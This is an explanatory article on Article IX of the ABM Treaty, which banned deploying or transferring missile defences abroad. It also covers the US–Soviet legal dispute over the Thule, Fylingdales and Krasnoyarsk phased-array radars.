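# Article IX of the ABM Treaty: the ban on placing missile defences abroad or transferring them to other states

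## What Article IX said and why the treaty needed it

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty was an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to keep their defences against long-range nuclear missiles very small. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It entered into force on 3 October that year and ended on 13 June 2002, after the United States withdrew. In Article IX, a single sentence, each government promised not to station such defences abroad or transfer them to other countries.

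A missile defence of that period consisted mainly of a radar to identify and track an incoming warhead, an interceptor missile to destroy it in flight, and a launcher to fire the interceptor. In the American design, the interceptor carried a nuclear charge.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave themselves open to attack because each deterred the other by being able to strike back after a first blow. If one built a nationwide defence, the other would add missiles to get through it and fit them with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile deliver several warheads to separate targets. The extra warheads would then create pressure for more interceptors. On 15 June 1972, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, argued to members of Congress that a cap on defences "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive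 systems", according to *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr 2001), a collection of declassified documents.

Kissinger had come to this view late. In May 1969 he advised Nixon that a ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest", because it would leave the Soviet Union better able to retaliate after an American first strike. The administration wanted to build Safeguard, a system with twelve sites, but Congress was reluctant to pay for it. The Senate approved the first funding in August 1969 only on the vice-president's casting vote. In August 1970 CIA analysts noted that the Soviet Union had scaled back Moscow's defences, probably because Soviet planners had recognised that a determined attacker could overwhelm them or exhaust their interceptors. Limited funding and doubts about the technology therefore added to the strategic case for limits.

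### What each side could keep

Article III of the treaty allowed each country a small defence of two places, its capital and one field of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos. Each site could have a radius of 150 kilometres and hold at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. The centres of the two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart. According to the official American introduction to the treaty, in the Federation of American Scientists' online copy, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, this was because two neighbouring sites could have merged into a regional defence or the beginnings of a national one. Article I banned a national defence altogether, along with any "base" on which a government might later build one.

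A 1974 protocol cut the number of sites each side was allowed from two to one. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, and the United States kept its defence of the missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota. Each side could change its site once. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *ABM Treaty*, the Grand Forks system had been inactive since 1976.

The treaty also let each country keep up to fifteen launchers at test ranges, which in 1972 were White Sands in New Mexico and Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific for the Americans, and Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan for the Soviets. Article V banned both countries from developing, testing or deploying ABM systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land, which left only fixed land-based systems, in known places and in limited numbers.

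### One sentence, three duties

Article IX's stated purpose was to "assure the viability and effectiveness of this Treaty". Each party undertook "not to transfer to other States, and not to deploy outside its national territory ...".

On the day of signature, the heads of the two delegations also initialled seven agreed statements on how they read the treaty. The last, Agreed Statement G, concerned Article IX. According to the text that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the parties understood the article to include a duty "not to provide to other States technical descriptions or blueprints". This duty covered documents "specially worked out for the construction of" ABM systems and components, again only those "limited by the Treaty".

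Together the two texts ban three acts, which differ in what another government gains. A government that deploys a launcher abroad still owns and commands it. If it transfers the launcher, another government has it, wherever it stands. If it provides the designs, no launcher moves, but the other government gains the means to build its own. When the Department of State (1972) sent the treaty to Nixon on 10 June, its covering letter linked Statement G only to the transfer half of Article IX. On that reading, providing a design is a form of transfer, and the blueprint rule spells out part of the duty already in the article.

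Article IX's wording on foreign territory is narrower than the wording elsewhere in the treaty. It covers only deploying, while Article V covers developing, testing and deploying. Statement G is also narrow, covering drawings made for building an ABM system but not general knowledge of radar or rocketry.

### "Limited by this Treaty"

All three duties applied only to ABM systems and components as the treaty defined them. Under Article IX, either government could station any other device abroad, sell it or publish the plans. Most later disputes over the article therefore became disputes about whether a device met that definition.

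Article II defined an ABM system by its function, as any system built to stop strategic ballistic missiles "or their elements" in flight. It said such systems "currently" consisted of interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, and the word "currently" was important because it kept that list from limiting the definition. The Department of State explained to Nixon that, because the definition was functional, a future system made of other components would still be an ABM system, and that Article III would not permit its deployment. In Agreed Statement D, the two sides added that they would discuss specific limits if systems "based on other physical principles" appeared. A new device could assist an ABM system as an adjunct, but it counted as a component if it could replace an interceptor, a launcher or a radar.

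Under Article II, a missile or radar counted as an ABM component if it was built and deployed for an ABM role or was of a type "tested in an ABM mode". A launcher counted if its builders meant it for ABM interceptors. The treaty did not explain what testing in an ABM mode meant. On 7 April 1972 the American delegation tried to clarify the phrase with a list of examples, in a unilateral statement that the Soviet side did not sign. An interceptor would qualify, for instance, if its owner flew it against a target that moved like a strategic ballistic missile. Article II does not define "strategic" either.

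The ban also covered components that were under construction, in testing, under overhaul or in mothballs, so a government could not send launchers to an ally as unfinished or retired equipment.

The Department of State said explicitly that the treaty did not restrict air defence, space tracking or intelligence systems as such, provided that nobody converted them to an ABM role or tested them in one. Early-warning radars, which detect an attack but do not guide interceptors, did not count as ABM radars, and Article VI dealt with their location separately.

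Article IX applied to ABM systems and components "limited by this Treaty". These included permitted systems, because the treaty limited their number and location. The phrase is easy to misread as "prohibited by this Treaty", as NTI does when it summarises Statement G as a rule against sharing blueprints of prohibited systems. Under that reading, either government could have given an ally the plans for the fixed, land-based launchers that the treaty permitted at Grand Forks and Moscow.

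### A hundred launchers on an ally's soil

Suppose that in 1975 the United States has a hundred launchers at Grand Forks, the most the treaty allows, and builds a hundred more in an allied country, with American crews to run them.

Article I does not clearly forbid the United States from placing launchers with American crews on an ally's soil. Its main ban concerns a defence of "the territory of its country", and these launchers would protect another country. It also bars the defence of an "individual region", but lawyers could dispute whether that includes a region abroad. Article III is a stronger obstacle because its opening words forbid any deployment outside the areas it describes, which on a strict reading rules out the foreign site. But those areas are a national capital and a field of ICBM silos, so one could argue that the article limits only defences at home. Article IX explicitly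 bans deployment abroad, so in this case it mostly removed doubt about whether the treaty already did so.

Now suppose Washington sold the hundred launchers, with their interceptors and radar, to the ally, whose own soldiers ran them. Articles I and III would not prevent the sale, because they restrict only what each party deploys. The United States would not have deployed these launchers, and the ally is not a party. An inspector would still count a hundred American launchers. Soviet planners, however, would face two hundred interceptors on the Western side, twice as many as the treaty had led them to expect, and the second hundred might well draw on American radar data. This was the main gap that Article IX closed, by banning transfers to other states.

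Washington could have kept its hardware at home, sent an ally the designs to build its own ABM system, and argued that it had not transferred one. Agreed Statement G ruled this out by clarifying that Article IX also barred the parties from giving other states technical descriptions or blueprints specially worked out for building ABM systems or their components.

The same reasoning applies to the Soviet Union and one of its Warsaw Pact allies. For both sides, the danger was greater after 1974 because the Protocol had halved the number of launchers each could have. A hundred launchers abroad would have increased a side's total by half under the original limit of 200, and doubled it under the later limit of 100.

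### Article X, and allies who had signed nothing

If the ally designed and built its own hundred launchers, without American hardware or plans, neither Article IX nor any other article prohibited it. The treaty bound only the two states that had signed it. A host state could ask for interceptors, offer land for them or accept a shipment without breaching the treaty, and any breach would be the supplier's.

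The allies were not parties to the treaty and had no duties under it, so the drafters restricted what the two parties could agree with them. Under Article X each party undertook "not to assume any international obligations which would conflict with this Treaty". Without this article, a government might have signed a pact promising an ally a missile defence, then told the other superpower that it could not honour both agreements. Article X made signing such a pact a breach in itself, even before construction began. In its letter to Nixon, the Department of State reported that no existing American obligation was inconsistent with the treaty. It added that Washington had consulted its allies regularly during the talks and had agreed to nothing that harmed their interests.

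### Where the clause came from

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced the treaty, opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. In April 1970 the United States proposed, among other options, that each country defend only its capital. It may have expected the Soviets to refuse, but they showed interest. The Americans later asked for sites at missile fields as well. Kissinger privately admitted he had "no military rationale" for this.

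From the autumn of 1970 the talks stalled over what a wider agreement should contain. In one dispute that bears on Article IX, the two sides could not agree whether to count American "forward-based" systems, the aircraft and other means of delivering nuclear weapons that the United States kept in NATO Europe. They therefore already disagreed about the status of one superpower's weapons on an ally's territory when they began drafting a treaty on defences.

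Kissinger broke the deadlock privately. According to *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press), he offered the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, conditional American acceptance of an ABM agreement at the Soviet embassy on 9 January 1971, without telling senior American officials that the channel existed. In May the two governments announced that they would concentrate on a permanent treaty on defences while also working out some restrictions on offensive weapons, according to the PIR Center (2024), a Russian research institute. An American memorandum from that summer, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, records the impression that Soviet negotiators now regarded the ABM agreement as a separate instrument. By January 1972 the delegations were working from a joint draft with numbered articles.

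The origin of Article IX is hard to trace. It was in the draft by 18 April 1972, when the American delegation stated that the article set no precedent for offensive arms. Statement G is dated 26 May, the day of signature. Who proposed the article or the statement is not recorded in the best-known published sources. Burr lists futuristic weapons, the definition of an ABM system, the ban on national defences and the long haggling over sites as the matters his documents shed light on. He does not list transfer to other states, and he cautions that officials have not declassified all the relevant material. The index to the Office of the Historian's volume of SALT documents has long entries for radars, launchers and "Allied interests", but none for transfer, third countries or Article IX.

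One possible explanation is that the clause caused little disagreement. The papers that reached Nixon and Kissinger dealt with what the two sides fought over, and the delegations could have agreed on a rule that suited both without sending a memorandum to the White House. The index is weak evidence for this, since it reflects what its editors chose to print.

Each side's fears also have to be inferred from the setting. The United States had allies and bases around the edge of the Soviet Union, and Soviet negotiators were already objecting to American forces there, so Moscow had the more obvious reason to want missile defences kept at home. That suggests the proposal was Soviet, though this is only a guess. Washington had its own interest in keeping Soviet interceptors out of Eastern Europe and Cuba. The form of Statement G gives some indication of its purpose. The parties wrote that they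 "understand" Article IX to include the duty not to share blueprints, and negotiators use such language to settle a doubt about a text without reopening its wording.

### Checking compliance

Neither side could send inspectors. Under Article XII, each relied on its own "national technical means", chiefly photographic satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's means or deliberately hide things from them. Satellites were reasonably well suited to checking the ban on deployment abroad, because a launcher complex with a large fixed radar takes years to build and is visible from orbit in any country. They were less useful for detecting transfers, because a photograph of a launcher does not show who owns it, and they could not detect the passing of blueprints.

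Questions and complaints went to the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), a confidential US-Soviet body that the two governments set up by a memorandum of 21 December 1972. Each government sent a commissioner, an executive officer and a delegation. Under Article XIII, the commission was to consider questions of compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", agree procedures for dismantling equipment, and discuss amendments. The Department of State expected one side to raise something its satellites had seen and the other to supply information to clear the matter up. Supplying that information was voluntary. The commission could not impose sanctions or other penalties, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), an American advocacy group, points out. It had no judge and no vote, so a dispute stayed open if the two delegations could not agree.

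According to the official introduction in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty, the Soviet Union responded to every case the United States raised by either stopping the activity or supplying information that resolved American concerns. This is the American account of American complaints, and it doesn't cover what happened to Soviet ones.

Article XV allowed either party to withdraw from the treaty on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. It had to state what those events were. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the US withdrawal took effect the following June, ending the three duties in Article IX.

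## The legal argument over the radars at Thule and Fylingdales

In the 1980s the Soviet Union accused the United States of breaking the ABM Treaty by building new early-warning radars on the territory of two allies. One was at Thule, an American air base in north-west Greenland, a Danish territory. The Pentagon planned the other for Fylingdales, a Royal Air Force station in Yorkshire.

In public, Moscow based its objection to the radars on Article VI, which restricted where each side could put early-warning radars. The main dispute was whether replacing an old radar counted as deploying a new one. Although the radars were American equipment on allied soil, Article IX would have applied only if they were ABM components, and neither Moscow nor Washington publicly classed them as such.

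### The old radars and their replacements

In 1972 the United States had radars at both sites as part of its Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which had a third station at Clear, Alaska. The radars at Thule and Fylingdales used fixed parabolic antennas and rotating dishes. Those at Thule had been in service since 1960 and included four fixed antennas, each 400 feet wide, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Radar Warning System at Edge of World Angers Soviets, Eskimos*. Thule lies on the polar path between the Soviet and American heartlands, so its operators could see Soviet missiles rising over the Arctic and confirm what satellites had detected.

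In July 1983 the US Air Force hired Raytheon, an American defence company, to build a large phased-array radar at Thule. Raytheon built it on an existing, unused platform at the site. The radar cost about $100 million and began operating on 24 June 1987. It had two flat faces, each with 2,650 electronic elements, which together covered an arc of 240 degrees. It had a range of 3,200 miles. The old system had covered 40 degrees less and had a range 200 miles shorter. Each shift now needed 13 people instead of 26. The base commander, Colonel James Knapp, told a newspaper that the radar would perform "exactly the same mission as the old radar, only more efficiently".

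Raytheon received the Fylingdales contract later, in the autumn of 1988. Construction began in mid-1989, and the radar entered service in 1992. Its three faces covered every direction. The new building went up near the existing radars. A November 1986 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S.-Soviet Radar Race Could Stall Arms Control*, had wrongly placed the new site several miles from the old one, which would have made it harder to call the new radar a replacement.

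By August 1988 workers at Thule had almost finished dismantling the old equipment. At Fylingdales they were to start only after the new radar was working, according to *National Security Decision Directive 313*, in Foreign Relations of the United States. The directive contains President Ronald Reagan's approved instructions for the American delegation to the treaty's third five-year review, held in Geneva that month. Fylingdales would therefore have two sets of radars for a time, although it is hard to see how else the United States could have avoided a gap in its warning.

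### Why the treaty restricted phased arrays

A dish radar points its beam in a new direction by turning its antenna. A phased array has no moving parts and steers its beam by slightly varying the timing of the signals from thousands of small elements. It can swing the beam across the sky in milliseconds, so one radar can follow many objects almost at once. A missile defence needs this ability because it has to track many warheads and direct interceptors towards them within minutes.

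Phased arrays also take years to build, while a government breaking out of the treaty could produce interceptors and launchers fairly quickly. If the radars were already in place, the other side would have much less warning. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the United States complained about a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, saying that large phased arrays "take years to build and are a key to providing a nation-wide defense". The same point applies to any radar of this kind.

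In July 1970, before the treaty was signed, American negotiators told the Soviet side that its Hen House early-warning radars could track warheads at great distances and so had "a significant ABM potential", according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the unilateral statements. But neither government wanted to give up early warning, because a country that can't see an attack coming is more likely to misread a false alarm or act in haste.

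The negotiators dealt with this by restricting where the radars could stand. A radar on the border that faces outward can detect approaching missiles, but it cannot track the warheads once they pass overhead towards targets in the interior, so it is little help in defending those targets beyond giving warning. A radar deep inside the country can track the warheads for longer, and an enemy would find it harder to destroy at the start of a war.

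### The limit of three million

Agreed Statement F allowed phased-array radars above a certain size only for a few purposes. It measured size by a radar's "potential", its mean emitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres, and set the limit at three million.

The measure combines power and antenna area because both help a radar detect objects. More power puts more radio energy on the object, and a larger antenna collects more of the echo. A radar with half the power and twice the antenna area searches the sky about as well, so a limit on power alone would have been easy to evade.

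The negotiators took the figure of three million from an ABM radar. Agreed Statement B set it as the potential of the smaller of the two large phased arrays that Article III allowed at a missile-field site. Agreed Statement F therefore applied to any phased array more powerful than a radar that the United States was already building for its missile defence.

The Los Angeles Times reported that Thule's faces were 84 feet (25.6 metres) square, which gives each an area of about 655 square metres. A face of that size would exceed the limit of three million watt-square metres at a mean power above roughly 4.6 kilowatts. If the working part of the face were instead a circle 84 feet across, its area would be about 515 square metres and the threshold would be about 5.8 kilowatts. Divided among 2,650 elements, either figure comes to about two watts each.

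These figures are for mean power, which is lower than peak power because a radar transmits in pulses. A transmitter that emits 20 kilowatts a quarter of the time has a mean power of 5 kilowatts, which would be about enough.

The United States did not dispute that Thule exceeded the limit. Under the 1988 instructions, the delegation was to answer Soviet concern about the radar's potential by saying that the potential was "not relevant", because the treaty allowed legitimate early-warning radars to exceed three million. That was correct, provided the radar was in a permitted place.

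### What Article VI allowed

Agreed Statement F permitted phased arrays above the limit for five uses: as ABM radars in a deployment area under Article III, as ABM radars at a test range under Article IV, for early warning as provided in Article VI, for tracking objects in space, and as national technical means of checking compliance. Both governments agreed that Thule and Fylingdales were mainly for early warning, so the Article VI exception was the relevant one.

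Article VI(b) of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* barred each party from deploying early-warning radars "in the future" unless they stood on the edge of its own territory and faced outward. This applied to early-warning radars of every kind, including dishes. The words "in the future" exempted existing radars, so nobody claimed that the United States had to remove its old equipment at Thule and Fylingdales.

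Greenland and Yorkshire are not on the edge of American territory, and the United States did not argue otherwise. The new radars therefore broke Article VI(b) if they were deployments "in the future", but might not have if they were a continuation of the radars there in 1972.

Agreed Statement F is a little harder to reconcile with the American position than Article VI, because it lacks the words "in the future". Under it, the parties agreed not to deploy large phased arrays for early warning except as "provided for" in Article VI. Article VI provides for radars on the periphery. It does not ban older radars elsewhere, but it does not quite provide for them either. To satisfy both texts, the United States had to show either that Article VI implicitly provided for the old sites or that replacing a radar did not count as deploying one, and it argued both.

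### Which article Moscow invoked

The Soviet Union first objected to the radars privately, in the Standing Consultative Commission, in the autumn of 1983. Two recent events may have prompted the objection: Raytheon had received the Thule contract in July, and the United States had just complained in the commission about Krasnoyarsk. In 1985 Moscow made the charge public and offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the Americans gave up both of their new radars.

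On 24 July 1987, a month after the Thule radar began operating, the Soviet Foreign Ministry protested again. According to the Los Angeles Times, it argued that the treaty prohibited such a "qualitatively new" system outside American territory and that Thule could become part of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence research programme. The newspaper's report does not mention Article VI or Article IX of the ABM Treaty by number. The reference to foreign territory might suggest Article IX, but it also fits Article VI, because a radar outside American territory cannot be on its periphery.

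*Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues, 1987) gives a more specific Soviet argument. On 21 November 1987 six senior officials, including the foreign and defence ministers, signed this paper on how to handle the compliance disputes at the coming summit. They relied on "article 6", which they took to forbid a phased-array warning radar outside national territory. This conflated Article VI with Agreed Statement F, since only the statement mentions phased arrays. The officials wrote that the new radars resembled ABM radars in their characteristics, but they did not claim that Article IX banned them.

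The paper is good evidence of what Soviet leaders considered their strongest argument, because they were writing only for each other. It also records the American defence that the new radars were modernised versions of the old ones, but offers no reply.

The fullest public version of the Soviet argument is the *Soviet Statement in Connection with the Third Review of the Treaty* (1988), published on 1 September, just after the Geneva review. It argues that the treaty allows large phased-array radars for early warning only on the periphery of national territory, facing outward, and that Thule is not on the edge of American territory. Since the Americans themselves had described Thule as a warning radar, deploying it was a violation, and Fylingdales was "a similar violation". The statement takes its wording from Article VI and its three-million limit from Agreed Statement F, but gives the limit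 in watts rather than watt-square metres.

Like the internal paper a year earlier, that statement also said construction at Fylingdales had begun. Raytheon received the contract only that autumn and began building in 1989, but the Soviet officials may have meant some earlier preparation of the site.

Elsewhere in the statement, the Soviet Union came close to making an argument under Article IX. It said that American radars of the Pave Paws type, the same type as Thule's, were powerful enough to serve as ABM radars. If a radar of that type in Greenland was an ABM radar, Article IX banned it. But the Soviet Union argued under Article I instead, saying that the radars on American soil, together with the one at Grand Forks, could form the base for a defence of the United States.

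Moscow probably had two reasons for not invoking Article IX. First, Article VI let it use the American description of Thule as a warning radar, whereas Article IX would have required it to prove that description false. Second, the Soviet Union was building its own network of large phased-array warning radars, which Washington said might support a national missile defence. If Moscow had claimed that radars of this kind were ABM radars, Washington could have used the same claim against the Soviet network.

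Directive 313 includes a prepared reply on Article IX, but this does not show that Soviet delegates had used the argument. They may have used it in the Standing Consultative Commission, whose talks were confidential.

### When a warning radar becomes an ABM component

One American critic did argue that the new radars would break the ban on deployment abroad, as well as the rule on early-warning radars. Stephen Schwartz, a nuclear-policy analyst at the University of California, Santa Cruz, reasoned in *Updating radars violates treaty* (The Christian Science Monitor, September 1986) that both superpowers accepted phased arrays as possible ABM components.

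Under Article II, a radar counted as an ABM radar if its owner had built and deployed it for an ABM role, or had tested its type in an ABM mode. A possible ABM role was not enough. Agreed Statement F allows large phased arrays for tracking satellites and for checking compliance, and listing these uses separately would make little sense if every large phased array were already an ABM radar.

The evidence that the United States built the Thule radar for an ABM role is thin. Colonel Knapp said the Air Force needed the radar whether or not SDI went ahead. Fischer wrote in *The Modernization of the US Radar Installation at Thule, Greenland* (1993) that the radar was meant to improve attack warning and attack assessment (working out how large an attack is and where it is going). He thought it was unlikely to be much use in missile defence. Fischer worked for the Danish Ministry of Defence, and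 his government had an interest in that conclusion because the radar had become a major political issue in Denmark in early 1987.

His account also supports Washington's case less than it seems to. At the 1988 review, the United States objected that Krasnoyarsk was part of a network with a potential for "attack assessment in support of ballistic missile defense". If attack assessment made a Soviet radar suspicious, it is hard to call the same function at Thule harmless. The better American argument is that Krasnoyarsk scanned across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory, while Thule scanned the Arctic and the North Atlantic, far from the cities and missile fields that an American defence would have had to protect.

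The rule on testing was stricter in one respect, because it applied to types of radar and not just to the individual radar tested. In 1978 the two governments agreed in the commission that a radar was tested in an ABM mode if, for example, it tracked a strategic missile while an ABM radar was also tracking the missile and guiding an interceptor. Tracking a missile was not enough by itself, since otherwise the ordinary work of a warning radar would have counted as ABM testing. The United States applied the rule to two Soviet radars at Gomel, in what is now Belarus. It argued that the Soviet Union could not deploy them there for any purpose because it had tested radars of those types in an ABM mode. On the same reasoning, if the United States had used a radar of Thule's type in an interception test in the Pacific, the radar in Greenland would have become an ABM component, and Article IX would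 have banned it, even if the radar itself had not changed.

The treaty also forbade the parties, in Article VI(a), to give any radar that was not an ABM radar the capability to counter strategic missiles, wherever it stood. Soviet delegates seem to have had something like this rule in mind when they quoted private contractors' testimony to Congress and alleged that Thule and Fylingdales contained elements that would raise them to the performance of ABM radars. The United States replied that the Soviet side had taken the testimony out of context and that the allegation was baseless.

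Satellite images could not easily show whether a radar was an ABM radar. In 1988 the Soviet Union proposed that the two sides agree on features that would distinguish ABM radars from others. In its instructions, the United States rejected sorting radars by features visible to satellites, arguing that the results would be ambiguous and that a radar had to be judged by its role alongside other systems. This seems technically right, but it meant that when the United States said Thule was not an ABM radar, the Soviet Union had to rely partly on American assurances about the radar's purpose.

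### The case for modernisation

The American defence, set out in the instructions printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, relied first on the words "in the future" in Article VI(b). The article restricted only deployments after 1972, and the stations at Thule and Fylingdales were older. Neither side had proposed a limit on modernising the early-warning radars that existed then, and the treaty did not contain one, so modernisation did not require express permission.

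Washington argued that Article VI(b) "grandfathers" the sites for early warning, not merely the radars that stood there in 1972. By its reasoning, installing a new radar for the same purpose at the same site was modernisation by replacement, and so did not count as a "deployment" under Agreed Statement F either.

Washington also appealed to the purpose of the rules. The negotiators had wanted to preserve early warning while keeping large phased arrays out of the interior of each country, where they might support a missile defence. The new radars at Thule and Fylingdales continued to provide early warning and were far from the American interior. This is the most persuasive part of the American case, because if the radars could do little to defend the United States, a strict reading would have forced the Americans to keep obsolete equipment running for almost no gain in Soviet security.

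Finally, the instructions accused Moscow of inconsistency. In several sessions of the commission, the Soviet Union had claimed a right to modernise its own warning network with phased arrays as its older radars wore out. The accusation was fair as a debating point but legally weak. All the new Soviet radars except Krasnoyarsk stood on the Soviet periphery and faced outward. Article VI allowed entirely new radars there, so Moscow did not need a right of modernisation to build them.

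The British government took the same position as Washington. In February 1986 Lord Trefgarne, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that the treaty did not prohibit modernising existing early-warning radars, according to Hansard (1986), the record of debates in Parliament. Tim Renton repeated the argument for the Foreign Office in another written answer that December (Hansard, 1986). In July 1987 his colleague David Mellor added that the work would be in "full conformity" with American obligations (Hansard, 1987).

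These answers add little independent weight. Britain was not a party to the treaty and wanted the radar, and the ministers gave no reason beyond the age of the site. By 1988 the American delegation had a paragraph on Fylingdales that the British government had approved, so the two governments were at least coordinating what they said.

Under the American reading, Article VI protected every early-warning site that existed in 1972, so the United States could also have put a phased array at Clear, in inland Alaska. The instructions claimed a right to modernise there too, but the delegation was to mention Clear only if the Soviet side brought it up.

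### The case that these were new deployments

Critics of the radars accepted that the old equipment was legal. They argued that the United States had deployed new radars in the ordinary sense of "deploy", because after 1972 it had ordered them, built new structures to hold them and switched them on. The new radars were for early warning and were not on the American periphery. On this view, the words "in the future" protected the radars of 1972 for as long as they lasted, but gave no right to replace them.

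Article VII of the treaty allows the "modernization and replacement of ABM systems or their components", subject to the treaty's other provisions, but the treaty has no similar clause for early-warning radars. The opinion article in the Los Angeles Times pointed out that Article VII did not help the United States, because an early-warning radar is not an ABM component.

Article VII contained the treaty's only express right to modernise, and it covered ABM systems and their components. Washington could not invoke it by calling the radars components, because Article IX would then have banned them from Greenland and England. If they were not components, neither article applied. In its instructions, Washington therefore used Article VII as an analogy, arguing that the treaty was generally permissive about modernisation and that its silence on early-warning radars should be read in that light.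 But the silence can equally be read as withholding permission, since the negotiators expressly allowed the modernisation of ABM systems and could have added early-warning radars to the same sentence.

American officials also compared the new radar at Thule, which sat on an existing platform, to Grandpa's axe, which has had two new handles and a new head but is still Grandpa's axe. The newspaper article replied that the United States had turned the axe into a chainsaw, and that chainsaws were illegal. This is a good reply because it addresses the kind of radar rather than the age of the site, and Agreed Statement F placed phased-array radars above a certain size under rules that did not apply to dish radars.

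### Replacing a fixed radar with a mobile one

In 1986 the Aspen Strategy Group, an American forum on security policy, also found that the treaty gave no strong legal basis for replacing the radars at the two sites with large phased arrays. The group's co-chairman was Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser to a Republican president, so it was not simply a group of Reagan's opponents.

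The group compared this with replacing a fixed ABM radar with a mobile one. If the United States had replaced a fixed radar at Grand Forks with a truck-mounted one in the same place and for the same purpose, it could have called the change modernisation, which Article VII expressly allows for ABM radars. But the new radar would have been illegal, because Article V bans mobile land-based ones. A right to modernise does not allow a government to replace a loosely limited kind of equipment with a kind that is separately banned.

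The comparison refutes the broad claim that any replacement at an old site is lawful. It is weaker against the narrower claim that Article VI protected the sites for early warning. Article V has no exception for mobile radars at old sites, but Agreed Statement F has one for early warning under Article VI, and the two governments disagreed about how far it went. The comparison applies to the narrower claim only if that exception did not cover Thule and Fylingdales. The wording supports that reading, for the reasons given above, but the comparison doesn't prove it.

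### Looking in every direction

Article VI(b) also required new early-warning radars to be "oriented outward". Thule's two faces covered 240 degrees, the same as the Pave Paws radars on American soil. Washington defended the Pave Paws coverage by saying that those radars mainly watched the oceans and that a wide view reduced the number of sites it needed. That argument can't justify the Fylingdales radar, which covered 360 degrees and so was not oriented outward.

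The coverage did not strictly change the legal result. If Article VI protected the site, its rule on orientation did not apply there; otherwise, the radar was already in breach because Yorkshire is not on the American periphery. The coverage matters more as evidence of whether the new radars were really replacements. Thule gained 40 degrees of coverage and 200 miles of range, which seems modest for new equipment after 27 years.

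The purpose of the rule also makes the all-round view less troubling than it sounds. The negotiators wanted to stop a radar from looking back over its owner's territory, where it might help to defend targets in the interior. Yorkshire is across the Atlantic from the American interior, so a radar there threatened the treaty much less than a three-faced radar in Kansas would have.

### What the Air Force told Congress in 1980

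The Reagan administration claimed that the Carter administration had already approved phased arrays at Thule and Fylingdales as lawful. But in April 1980, during Carter's last year in office, the Air Force told Congress that it had decided against phased arrays there, partly because they might conflict with the ABM Treaty.

The approval that Reagan officials cited seems to have been a low-level study that no senior official had endorsed. William Perry, who was responsible for treaty compliance at the Pentagon under Carter, said he had never approved the radars. He later joined the Aspen group's criticism.

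How the parties behave after signing a treaty is a recognised guide to what it means, so the testimony counts against the American case, though not heavily. The Air Force spoke only of a potential conflict and gave it as just one of its reasons. A government may also avoid a doubtful step out of caution without conceding that it is illegal. Still, the testimony shows that the Air Force, which wanted good warning radars, did not regard modernisation by replacement as an obvious right three years before it ordered a replacement.

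### The negotiators' opinions

The Americans who had negotiated the treaty disagreed about the radars. Gerard Smith, the head of the delegation, thought they were probably violations. So did John Rhinelander, its legal adviser, and Raymond Garthoff, its executive secretary. Sidney Graybeal, another member of the delegation and later the first American commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission, strongly defended both radars.

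The three-to-one split among these men does not settle what the treaty means, particularly as some of them had taken sides in the wider debate. Smith chaired the board of the Arms Control Association, which campaigned to protect the treaty from Reagan's missile defence plans. Graybeal's view deserves more attention than it would get from a simple count, because his work on the commission dealt with this kind of question. The negotiating record might have shown what the two delegations had said to each other about replacing old radars, but it was still classified when these men gave their opinions.

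In 1987 Rhinelander rated the two radars on a scale from zero, for full compliance, to 100, for the clearest possible violation. He gave Thule about 60 and Fylingdales about 70. He may have rated Fylingdales higher because its radar was to be a new structure with an all-round view, while Thule's reused an existing platform and had a limited arc.

Those scores seem about right. The critics have the stronger argument from the text, because the United States had to read "deploy" unusually narrowly and rely on a right to modernise that the treaty gave only to ABM systems. But the American position fits the treaty's purpose better, because radars so far from the United States could contribute little to its defence.

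## How the radar complaint was handled

The treaty had no court, so the two governments could settle the Soviet complaint about Thule and Fylingdales only by agreement. From autumn 1983 they argued about it, always alongside an American complaint about a Soviet radar in Siberia, and the Soviet government tried to trade one complaint for the other.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In mid-1983 American intelligence discovered a large phased-array radar under construction at Abalakovo, north of the city of Krasnoyarsk. It stood about 740 kilometres from the nearest Soviet border, according to *The ABM Treaty and National Security*, an American study written in 1990. It faced north-east across Soviet territory, towards a border that American officials said was 4,600 kilometres away. If it was an early-warning radar, it violated Article VI(b)'s conditions on both location and direction.

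Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed anywhere. Washington did not believe this, and Reagan's 1988 instructions, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, list the reasons. The radar's angle suited searching the horizon, where missiles first come into view. It could not have followed Soviet spacecraft as they entered orbit or landed, and satellites in medium and high orbits would have crossed its field of view only occasionally. It also resembled other Soviet warning radars and filled a large gap in their coverage.

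Cost is the most likely reason for the illegal site. *The ABM Treaty and National Security* argues that filling the gap lawfully would have taken one or even two radars in north-eastern Siberia, far from the main transport routes. The study also gives reasons to doubt that the radar could have served a missile defence. It was to operate at about 150 megahertz, less than a tenth of the frequency of modern ABM radars. This low frequency would have made its tracking less accurate and left it vulnerable to blinding by nuclear explosions. The buildings had fragile windows and relied on outside power.

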